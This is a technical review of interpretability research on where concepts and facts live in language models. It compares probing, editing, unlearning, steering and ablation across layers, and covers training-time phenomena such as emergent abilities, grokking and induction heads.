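An edit at the right location can also fail because the edit itself is poor. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An existing method trains a probe on every head, picks the 16 heads whose probes are most accurate, and adds a difference-of-means vector to each one's output.

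With that method, location appeared to matter a lot. Steering the 16 selected heads worked far better than steering random sets of 16, many of which had no noticeable effect. But the probe and the steering vector come from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe may also get a noisy vector, which alone could explain why the random heads failed.

Wang and Veitch replaced these vectors with trained ones. The training data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and the training pushed the model to prefer true answers over false ones. The edit could add to the residual stream only through the chosen heads. At each layer it added

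(a·o) × (sum of W(h)b(h) over the chosen heads)

where o contains the outputs of all the heads in that layer, b(h) is the trained vector for head h, and W(h) carries that head's output into the stream. The trained vector a controls how strong the edit is for a given input.

The 16 selected heads now did about as well as training without any restriction on heads, but the random sets were often just as good. Without that comparison, someone could reasonably have concluded that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched unrestricted training, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

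The single-head edits are slightly less local than they sound, because only b is restricted to the chosen head. The strength a·o can depend on all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit may use information from the layer's other heads. Location still made some difference, since edits to the other 19 heads fell short.

Even so, a successful edit is weak evidence of location. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,024 heads held truthfulness, that editing it always worked, and that editing any other head worked 5 times in 24. If an engineer picks a head at random and the edit succeeds, the probability that it is the right head is

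1 / (1 + 1023 × 5/24) ≈ 0.5%

That is about five times the starting probability of 1 in 1,024, but it is still tiny. Success with ROME would be even less informative about the layer, because ROME succeeds almost everywhere. To support a claim about location, an engineer has to show that an edit of the same quality fails at other locations.

Steering with a difference of means worked better at the heads selected by probing. Probing predicted how well a simple method would work at a head, but not how well a better method could work there.

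### Explanation and unlearning

Hase and colleagues still see some value in causal tracing. It helped to show that MLPs retrieve facts at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average at that token than at others. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact while recalling it, which is a different question from where to change the fact. Monitoring a model requires even stronger evidence. Wang and Veitch point out that watching a few heads for signs of untruthfulness would work only if those heads were at least necessary for the behavior.

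Localization could matter more for unlearning, where engineers try to remove private data or dangerous knowledge. An edit that overrides a fact from another layer could leave the original in place. Even if the model stopped answering one question about it, someone might still recover the fact by rephrasing the question or retraining the model slightly.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing often selects the wrong components to edit. On their account, early MLPs look up a fact, such as an athlete's sport, and later components turn it into an answer. Methods that measure effects on the output tend to favor the later components. Guo and colleagues instead trained probes to read the athlete's sport at each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose rapidly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. This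 method selects layers by how much accuracy changes, although it picks a block of layers and not only the one with the largest change.

In one experiment they fine-tuned the MLPs in those layers to make the model forget which athletes play basketball while keeping other facts. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing), or at random. They also fine-tuned all the MLPs and the whole model. The table shows, as percentages, how often each model still gave the true sport, in the original wording and in a four-option multiple-choice format, and its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

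| Weights trained | Original wording | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs where probe accuracy rises rapidly | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching produced a model that never named the true sport in the original wording but still picked it 77% of the time in multiple choice. The probe-based choice did much better, though its lead over training the whole model was smaller. Guessing would score 25%, so the probe-based method and whole-model training had both removed any useful ability to pick the true sport.

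The gap was wider when Guo and colleagues edited models to assign individual athletes a new sport. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the probe-selected layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the others. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at locations chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for those edited in the probe-selected layers. But models edited in random components, random MLPs, all MLPs or without restriction were also competitive on this test, so it is better evidence against causal tracing than for the probe-selected layers.

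These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues confirm that tracing-based edits often do no better than training the whole model. They used the same block of layers for every athlete, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a single fact helps to choose which layer to edit for that fact.

The evidence supporting increments is limited to sports. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this kind of probe, so Guo and colleagues instead used a form of patching on it to find the MLPs that feed the answer-producing components. They also never compared their block with the layers where probe accuracy was highest, which would have directly tested increment against level.

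### When the location is known in advance

In all of these studies, nobody knew where the knowledge was stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on a group's details could change only the random 5% of eligible weights assigned to that group. The researchers then tried to make the models forget three groups and remember the other three.

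Each unlearning method's score measures how well its weight changes distinguished the weights that store the knowledge from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the strongest ordinary method, scored 0.515, and two methods that try to locate the knowledge first did no better. An "oracle" method that was given the location of the correct weights in advance scored 0.915. Judged only by the models' answers, though, SimNPO made the model forget the addresses almost as well as the oracle did. So even when knowledge has a definite location, a model can appear to have forgotten it although the unlearning method largely missed the weights that store it.

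The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the addresses. They fine-tuned each model on questions about other invented people, then prompted it 200 times about each of the 100 people it was supposed to have forgotten. The oracle's model leaked the fewest addresses. The two methods meant to locate the knowledge, MemFlex and a descendant of ROME called AlphaEdit, leaked many. The pattern didn't always hold. SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle for numerical details, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

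This is the best evidence here that knowing the right location helps, but the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods. A cleaner control would apply the oracle's objective to a random set of weights of the same size. The location was also unusual. The chosen weights were scattered at random through nearly the whole network, so no curve across layers, whether of levels or increments, could have found them.

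Ordinary training may not confine a fact to a small set of weights, and existing methods for finding such weights have a poor record. Boglioni and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that successful unlearning did not depend on targeting the weights that localization methods selected. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights from the start, so nobody has to search for it later.

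## Steering and ablation compared layer by layer

Steering and ablation need no training, so researchers can try them at every layer and compare the results with a curve of levels or increments. Most of the studies that did this in 2026 found better places to intervene than the probe's peak, although some of that evidence is weaker than it first looks. The layers where a concept grows fastest usually did no better.

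### Emotion steering in three multimodal models

The most direct comparison is in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*. Wang and colleagues measured how well probes read emotions at each layer of three models that handle text, sound and images, then steered each model one layer at a time. They number the layers from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Probe peak | Steering peak | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
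| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The last column is the correlation between the two curves across layers. Wang and colleagues had decided to treat reading and steering as separate if this correlation fell below 0.30 or if the peaks were at least five layers apart. In all three models the peaks were at least that far apart, but the correlation never fell below 0.30, so the two curves are somewhat similar even though their peaks are in different places.

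Wang and colleagues also drew the probe curve in an unusual way, by training the probes on activations from sound or images and testing them on text. The curve therefore partly measures how similarly a model represents emotion in different media, and the accuracy of a probe trained on text might peak at a different layer. In Qwen, the probes picked the right emotion out of five about 56% of the time.

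The paper's headline is that steering Qwen toward joy was 26 times as effective in the middle-to-late layers as at the probe's peak. That figure compares four layers with one:

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy (points) | 95% interval | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +54.9 | 39.3 to 69.3 | −9.8 |
| 18 alone | +15.2 | −0.4 to 31.3 | −6.7 |
| 27 alone | +2.1 | −7.8 to 12.8 | +1.9 |

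Moving single-layer steering from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplied the effect by about 7, and steering at four layers instead of one multiplied it by another 3.6. Wang and colleagues conclude that position matters more than the number of layers. The ratios support this conclusion, but the move added only 13 percentage points, while the extra layers added 40. Ratios are also unreliable when the smaller number is close to zero. Subtracting the random vector's effect from each row raises the combined ratio from 26 to more than 300.

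The failure at layer 27 seems to be real. In a larger sweep, with 20 prompts and five runs of each, single-layer steering had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5 or 25 to 27. The best layer was 18 for joy (+19.4 points), 17 for anger (+7.9) and 20 for sadness (+4.0). The evidence is mainly for joy, though, since GPT-5.5 confirmed a sizable effect for joy when it judged the text from four-layer steering, but found only about 2 points for anger and sadness.

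Qwen's probe curve was nearly flat by the time it peaked. It reached 95% of its maximum at layer 20, and in the same analysis steering worked best at layer 19. The first layer to reach 95% of the peak was therefore only one layer away from the best layer for steering. This fits Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt study, where the steering layer usually came at the start of a plateau.

The logit lens would have led to a later layer. The median rank of the emotion word was around 10,000 up to layer 22, then jumped to first or second place at layer 23. Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works after the emotion is stable but before the choice of word is fixed, and that a push at layer 27 comes too late. That can't be the whole explanation, because even a late push changes the output if the output layer is sensitive to its direction. The push at layer 27 may also have been too small, since Wang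 and colleagues used the same relative strength at both layers.

They also describe the steering peaks as an architectural invariant, because all three fall between 48% and 74% of the model's depth. This is a reasonable range to try first, but it covers about a quarter of the network and comes from only three models. MiniCPM's peak at layer 19 could also easily be noise, since steering it toward joy at four layers together raised the probability by only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

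### A formula fitted to each model

Wang and colleagues propose that steering needs two things, a readable concept and enough remaining layers to act on it:

steering effect at ℓ ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at ℓ − θ) × max(0, last layer − ℓ − τ)

They searched for the values of θ and τ that best predicted the steering peak in each model.

| Model | θ | τ | Predicted peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
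| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The two successes are weak evidence, because each model has two adjustable numbers and only one peak to match. In Phi-4, the cutoff τ largely determines the predicted peak. The last layer is 31, so the second factor is 17 − ℓ, which equals 1 at layer 16 and 0 from layer 17 onward. The predicted peak is layer 16, the last layer where the formula gives a nonzero effect.

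No setting of θ and τ could have predicted MiniCPM's steering peak at layer 19, because its probe accuracy peaks at layer 10. After layer 10, probe accuracy is never higher than it was at the peak and the number of remaining layers keeps falling, so the product can't reach a new maximum.

The fitted values also differ so much between models that an engineer would have to run a steering sweep to find them, and that sweep would already show the best layer. A more promising version might replace the number of remaining layers with a measured downstream gain, because more remaining layers help only if they amplify the push. In the toy model with a = 0.5, they hurt.

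### Ablating where a concept forms

Wang and colleagues didn't test the increments of their probe curve. The nearest test of that idea comes from *The Concept Allocation Zone*, which Henry published in May 2026 and revised in August. The separation score in full is

S(ℓ) = ‖μ₁(ℓ) − μ₂(ℓ)‖ / √(½(V₁(ℓ) + V₂(ℓ)))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average states for the two groups of texts, and V₁ and V₂ are the groups' total variances, summed over all the entries of the vector. To get the velocity, Henry averages S over three neighboring layers and subtracts the same average centered one layer earlier. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

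v(ℓ) = (S(ℓ+1) − S(ℓ−2)) / 3

Velocity is therefore one third of the rise over three steps. If S jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 between layers 3 and 4 and is otherwise flat, v is 0.2 at layers 3, 4 and 5, so we can't use v to tell which of those layers made the change.

Henry calls the region where a concept becomes separable its zone. In the original definition, a zone began where velocity stayed above half its maximum for at least two layers. On April 5, 2026, before running the full analysis, Henry published a prediction that ablation would work best in the middle of the zone. The proposed measure of success was

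(how much the ablation suppresses the target behavior) / (how much it changes predictions on unrelated text)

The prediction failed because the numerator of this ratio, suppression, often hardly depended on the layer. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the concept persisted after it formed, so ablating it at any later layer suppressed it about equally. Ablating it in the late layers did the least damage to unrelated text. Suppose suppression is 60% at every layer and the damage falls from 0.3 in the middle of the zone to 0.1 near the end of the network. The ratio then rises from 2 to 6, and the best layer is well past the zone. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the choice of layer mattered more.

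This is evidence against acting where the concept is growing, but it doesn't cleanly test acting at the largest change. Many separation curves have several humps, so Henry switched to a method that cuts each curve at its low points. The resulting zones cover the whole network, averaging 2.2 per concept, and the middle of a zone isn't necessarily where velocity is highest.

### Past the zone or just deeper

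Henry used ablation to find that directions taken past the zone worked better than those from the peak in 341 of 493 cases. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, also revised in August, Henry ablated each concept either at the peak of every zone or just past every zone, then measured the separation that remained at the model's last layer. Among the 391 cases with published averages, ablating just past the zones removed about 8 percentage points more of the separation.

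This score favors late ablation because the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept. Every concept also has one zone that ends at the last layer, and for that zone the "past the zone" site is the last layer. So the later set always included an ablation at the layer where Henry took the measurement.

To control for depth, Henry compared each layer past the zone with another layer at a similar depth. The layers past the zone did better in only 263 of 493 cases, which shows that being past the zone has no clear benefit beyond being deeper. The comparison didn't involve the peak, so it doesn't show that the peak is just as good.

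An earlier version of this control seemed to show the opposite, with the layers past the zone coming out ahead in 361 of 382 cases. But it compared ablating an average of 2.6 layers with ablating a single layer, which was also much shallower.

Ablating past the zone removed more separation than ablating randomly placed layers in 169 of 221 cases, but the random layers weren't matched for depth. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablating the later layers did better than ablating the peak for 9 of 17 concepts, but better than ablating randomly placed layers for only 6, so the peak is a weak baseline in some models.

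All of these results concern geometry, and they are partly circular. Separation is based on the difference between two averages, and the ablation removes the direction of that difference. The difference at the ablated layer is therefore zero by construction, so only the later layers are informative. Henry describes a small behavioral pilot that avoids this problem by measuring next-token predictions. The ablated directions affected those predictions in 27 of 28 models, but ablating at the peak did no better than ablating at a matched control layer.

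### A good layer with a bad direction

An intervention can also fail at a good layer because the vector is wrong. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this by changing the direction gradually while keeping the layer fixed. Their directions are

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how states vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w is just the difference of means. When λ is small, w moves toward a direction that separates the groups better by canceling variation they share.

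A state with two entries shows why the best probe and the best steering vector can differ. Suppose the first entry's average is 4 units higher in positive texts than in negative ones, and the second entry's average is the same in both. Each entry has a variance of 10, and their covariance is 9, so they share most of their variation. If the variation is bell-shaped, a probe that reads only the first entry ranks a random positive text above a random negative one 81% of the time. The best probe subtracts 0.9 times the second entry from the first, which cancels most of the shared variation, and it ranks the pair correctly 98% of the time.

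For steering, that subtraction wastes part of the push. A push of length 1 along the best probe's direction raises the first entry by only 0.74 and lowers the second by 0.67. If later layers respond only to the first entry, the push loses about a quarter of its effect.

Sadeghi and Becker found this split between probing and steering in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Probes worked best at a fairly small λ, where they ranked 96% to 98% of pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

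For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two was 27% to 56% more effective. Most of that gain seems to have come from a mismatch between the texts used for the probes and those used for steering. With matched texts, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The main finding, that steering works better along directions closer to the difference of means, was more robust and held in 59 of 60 cases across ten layers per model.

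The same sweep shows that the layer matters even when the direction is reasonable. These are some of the Llama results, with steering by the difference of means:

| Layer | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
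| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

In the upper layers, steering toward truthful answers almost stops working, even though probe scores barely change. Sentiment steering becomes stronger and then stays roughly level from about the middle of the network, so an engineer could choose almost any later layer. The range for truthfulness was much narrower in Gemma, where the steering effect fell from 0.561 at layer 21 to 0.381 at layer 24 and 0.046 at layer 27.

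Choosing a better direction only partly compensated for intervening at a poor layer. Sadeghi and Becker selected the best direction in Qwen on half the truthfulness questions and tested it on the other half. At layer 20, this raised the effect from 0.125 to 0.302, still below the 0.590 that the ordinary difference of means achieved at layer 14 on the same questions.

In Gemma-2-2B, the direction was bad for a different reason. Henry reports that concepts in this model are spread over many more dimensions than in most others, so 250 pairs of texts weren't enough for a reliable difference of means. Estimates from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models. After the estimated direction was removed, a probe still scored about 0.95 on held-out texts, so the concept was just as readable as before. A weak ablation result in this model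 is therefore almost no evidence about which layer matters.

### Later layers that undo the push

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, found that steering worked or failed in the same model depending on the direction used. They had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Probes at layer 9 predicted these ratings well from the model's internal states. But steering with the probes' weights at a single layer hardly changed the ratings. The researchers attribute this to later layers correcting the change.

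Steering with the same probe weights at seven layers did work. Steering with a difference of means worked at a single layer, which suggests that the direction was at least part of the problem. Later layers might cancel a push along the probe weights but not one along the difference of means. Patrawala and colleagues similarly found that a layer can reverse one part of what the previous layer wrote and amplify another. The difference of means also affected unrelated emotions less, although its largest effect on the target was smaller.

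Successful steering at seven layers doesn't show that all seven were needed. In a ten-layer version of the toy model with a = 0.5, each layer halves what it receives. A push after layer 4 reaches the output at 1.6% of its original size. Pushes of the same size after each of layers 1 to 7 add up at the output to about 25% of the size of one push, but half of that comes from the push after layer 7. An engineer who sees a large gain from steering at several layers should also try steering at only the latest of them.

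Wang and colleagues also saw a benefit from combining layers. For joy, 8 of the 12 pairs of layers they tested had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Combining layers helped less consistently with ablation. Henry ablated each concept just past every one of its zones, which removed more separation than the best single ablation in 13 of 16 cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but in none of 26 cases in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. One possible reason for the failures is that an early ablation changes the later states, so a direction estimated in the intact model no longer fits them.

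### Both rules on the same steering task

Sadeghi and Becker's published figures allow a comparison of steering at the peak with steering at the largest change, because they give probe scores and steering effects at the same ten layers. None of these studies was designed to make that comparison. The table applies both rules to those figures. It divides each increment by the number of layers between measurements and assigns the result to the later layer. The fixed layer is the one Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance, at about 44% of the model's depth.

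| Model and concept | Peak | Largest change | Fixed layer | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.333 (layer 14) | 0.309 (layer 8) | 0.333 (layer 14) | 0.455 (layer 10) |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 0.562 (layer 16) | 0.600 (layer 14) | 0.600 (layer 14) | 0.600 (layer 14) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 0.381 (layer 24) | 0.125 (layer 12) | 0.561 (layer 21) | 0.561 (layer 21) |
| Llama, sentiment | 0.849 (layer 14) | 0.228 (layer 8) | 0.849 (layer 14) | 1.135 (layer 28) |
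| Qwen, sentiment | 1.050 (layer 18) | 0.364 (layer 10) | 0.589 (layer 14) | 1.359 (layer 28) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 0.732 (layer 21) | 0.086 (layer 12) | 0.732 (layer 21) | 0.967 (layer 24) |

The peak layer has a larger effect than the layer of largest change in five of six cases. On average, the peak layer has 77% of the best layer's effect, and the layer of largest change has 41%. The fixed layer near the middle averages 78%, so using the probe curve to find the peak gave no average benefit over using that layer.

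The result for the largest change depends on the scale. The probe scores can't exceed 1, which compresses differences in the later layers. If we convert them to d′, which assumes bell-shaped scores, Gemma's largest change for truthfulness moves from layer 12 to layer 21, the best layer for steering. The peak then does better in only four of six cases, and the average for the largest change rises to 58%.

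On the other hand, the sweep probably makes the largest change look like a better guide than it is. The sweep starts an eighth of the way through each model, where the probes already score between 0.82 and 0.92. If most of the rise from chance happened before that, the true largest change is earlier than any layer measured, and steering at the earliest measured layers did almost nothing.

These comparisons are also not perfectly fair between layers, because Sadeghi and Becker equalized the side effects of different directions within a layer but not across layers. In Llama's truthfulness tests, the disturbance to neutral text was about 15 times as large at layer 28 as at layer 4. Six cases from three models and two datasets are too few to settle the question.

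### Why some studies favor the peak

Most of the studies that favor the peak measured a quantity more closely tied to the intervention. Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile uses the logit lens instead of a trained probe, and Hundia and colleagues measured d′ along the vector they planned to add. Wang and colleagues' probes were less closely tied to the intervention because they had to transfer from sound or images to text.

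Where steering works best also depends on the outcome measured. Billa measured the probability of a single token and found that steering worked best near the end of the network, while Wang and colleagues scored passages of up to 80 tokens and found that it worked best earlier. Sadeghi and Becker's two tasks show a similar contrast within the same models. Late steering raises their sentiment score, which compares the odds of positive and negative words, but hardly affects their truthfulness score, which compares whole answers. This isn't a controlled test, because the concept changes along with the outcome, but the contrast makes the difference between Billa's results and those of Wang and colleagues less surprising.

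Choosing the layer at the peak can sometimes work for long text too. Hundia and colleagues' d′ rule could also work well on free-form answers, though they tuned the steering strength at each layer and Wang and colleagues did not.

Depth explains some of the remaining disagreement. Billa's peak rule barely beat always steering at the second-to-last layer. Henry's later layers lost their advantage when compared with other layers at a similar depth, and in Sadeghi and Becker's data a fixed middle layer did as well as the peak. Hundia and colleagues' results lack such a comparison, but their full search included the middle layers, so they could calculate, without steering the models again, how much a fixed middle layer would have recovered.

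## Finding when a capability appears in training

Engineers can also try to prevent a behavior by changing the training instead of the finished model. To choose which stretch of training to change, they can plot the capability across checkpoints instead of layers, then pick the point where it is first detectable, where it rises fastest, or where it is highest.

Suppose researchers give a model a test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

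| Step | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 25 | 26 | 28 | 50 | 66 | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Increment | – | +1 | +2 | +22 | +16 | +6 | +2 | −1 |

The score changes most at step 15,000 and peaks at step 30,000. How early an improvement can be detected depends on the number of test questions. With 10,000 questions, the standard error near chance is about 0.4 percentage points, so the 26% score at step 5,000 is probably a real improvement. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 4.3 points, so no improvement is detectable until step 15,000 and the capability seems to appear all at once.

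A checkpoint reflects only the training that came before it, so whatever started a capability must have happened by the first checkpoint where the capability is detectable. The largest change between checkpoints shows when most of the visible progress happened, but less visible changes much earlier may have made that progress possible. The peak reflects all the training up to that point.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

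*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the researchers' choice of metric created most of these jumps.

Their argument starts from simple arithmetic. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For answers of five tokens, this gives:

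| Chance of getting one token right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all five right | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Expected number of wrong tokens | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The chance of getting one token right rises by the same amount at each step, and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. But the chance of getting the whole answer right rises by 5 percentage points at the first step and 26 at the last. If answers were ten tokens long, the weakest model would get about one in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a 100-question test.

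Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also deliberately produced jumps in image models by choosing suitable metrics.

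These experiments compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model. If the metric created the jump, the data from that stretch of training needn't be unusual. As in the earlier log-odds example, changing the scale can move the point of largest change without moving the peak.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. It measures accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The last two measures are continuous, but all three started to improve only once the model's loss (its average prediction error) on pretraining text fell below a certain threshold.

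This is good evidence that some abilities stay near chance for a long time and then improve, whatever the metric. It is weaker evidence that they improve suddenly during training. Loss usually falls slowly late in training, so a steep rise per unit of loss can still be a gradual rise per training step.

The dispute was still open in 2025 and 2026. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time, and interprets this as a real reorganization. Such a result is harder to attribute to the choice of one metric, though some of these measures would tend to move together anyway. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the answer depends on the task, the baseline and the course of learning. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*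 (2025) leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if a finer metric shows steady progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

For someone choosing when to intervene in training, whether a jump in performance happens at the same time as its cause matters more than whether the jump is real. Even a jump that appears under every metric can come long after the model has learned most of what the capability requires.

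### Grokking

The clearest example is grokking, in which a model memorizes its training examples early and only much later starts to get new ones right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The model soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100%.

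To find out what happened in between, they first worked out how the finished model adds. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds by rotating. More exactly, it represents the inputs a and b as sines and cosines at a few frequencies. It then gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

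Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. A wrong answer may come close to 1 at one frequency, but not at every one. This model used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When the researchers removed everything else from the output, the model's loss fell by 70%, so the other components were slightly harmful.

They then used this knowledge to compute two measures at the earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the model's loss when they keep only the five frequencies in its output, so it shows how well the rotation method would do alone. To get excluded loss, they remove only those five frequencies and compute the loss on the training pairs. If excluded loss rises, the model has started to rely on the rotation method even for pairs it had memorized.

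| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit that does the addition therefore mostly formed before epoch 9,400, while test loss was flat. The sudden improvement came during cleanup, when weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight toward zero, removed the memorized solution.

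Suppose, for example, that on a new pair the circuit scores the right answer 4 points above a wrong one, while the memorized part scores the wrong one 6 points above the right one. The model gets the pair wrong by 2 points. If weight decay then shrinks the memorized part's margin from 6 points to 3, the model gets the pair right by 1 point, although the circuit hasn't changed. In the real model, the circuit also kept improving during cleanup.

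The largest change in behavior is a poor guide to the cause here. It also can't point to particular training data, because Nanda and colleagues used all the training pairs at every step, so the model saw nothing new around epoch 10,000. Stopping the circuit from forming would have required acting thousands of epochs earlier, although turning off weight decay at epoch 9,400 might have delayed the visible jump. They found that less weight decay delayed grokking a lot and that grokking didn't happen without some form of regularization. But weight decay probably helps to form the circuit too, so changing it for the whole run can't separate the two phases.

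Restricted and excluded loss both require knowing the five frequencies, which the researchers got from the finished model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers typically derive such measures this way. The measures are therefore good for explaining a past run, but Nanda and colleagues concede that they couldn't have used them to predict when the jump would come.

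### Induction heads

In other cases the mechanism and the behavior seem to appear together. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared the formation of these heads with in-context learning, the ability to predict text better when more of it is available. The paper measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

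In-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, which is 1% to 2% of training for large models. The largest change and the start of the plateau almost coincide on this curve, so a researcher can use either one with little difference in the result.

The change was visible in individual predictions. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing the name "Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

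To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues made them easier to form. An induction head needs to know which token came before each earlier position, and a standard transformer needs two layers to work that out. They changed the keys, the vectors that attention heads use to find relevant positions, so that each one mixed in the previous position:

new key(j) = s·key(j) + (1 − s)·key(j − 1)

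Here j is the position and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, even one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise hardly develop. Models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual.

The date of the fastest rise therefore moved when the mechanism became easier to form. But the researchers changed the architecture for the whole run and didn't intervene during a particular window. The experiment supports using the largest change to date the mechanism's formation, but it doesn't show that an engineer should act at that date. The evidence is also better for small models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning from the start of the window to the end of training. The large models had no such ablations and only about 15 checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues also mention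 another possible explanation, that models learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would help induction heads and other mechanisms.

The component that matters can also change during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar jump in a small two-layer model. Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output lowered the finished model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Those heads had helped reduce the loss earlier in training, which an ablation run only on the finished model would miss.

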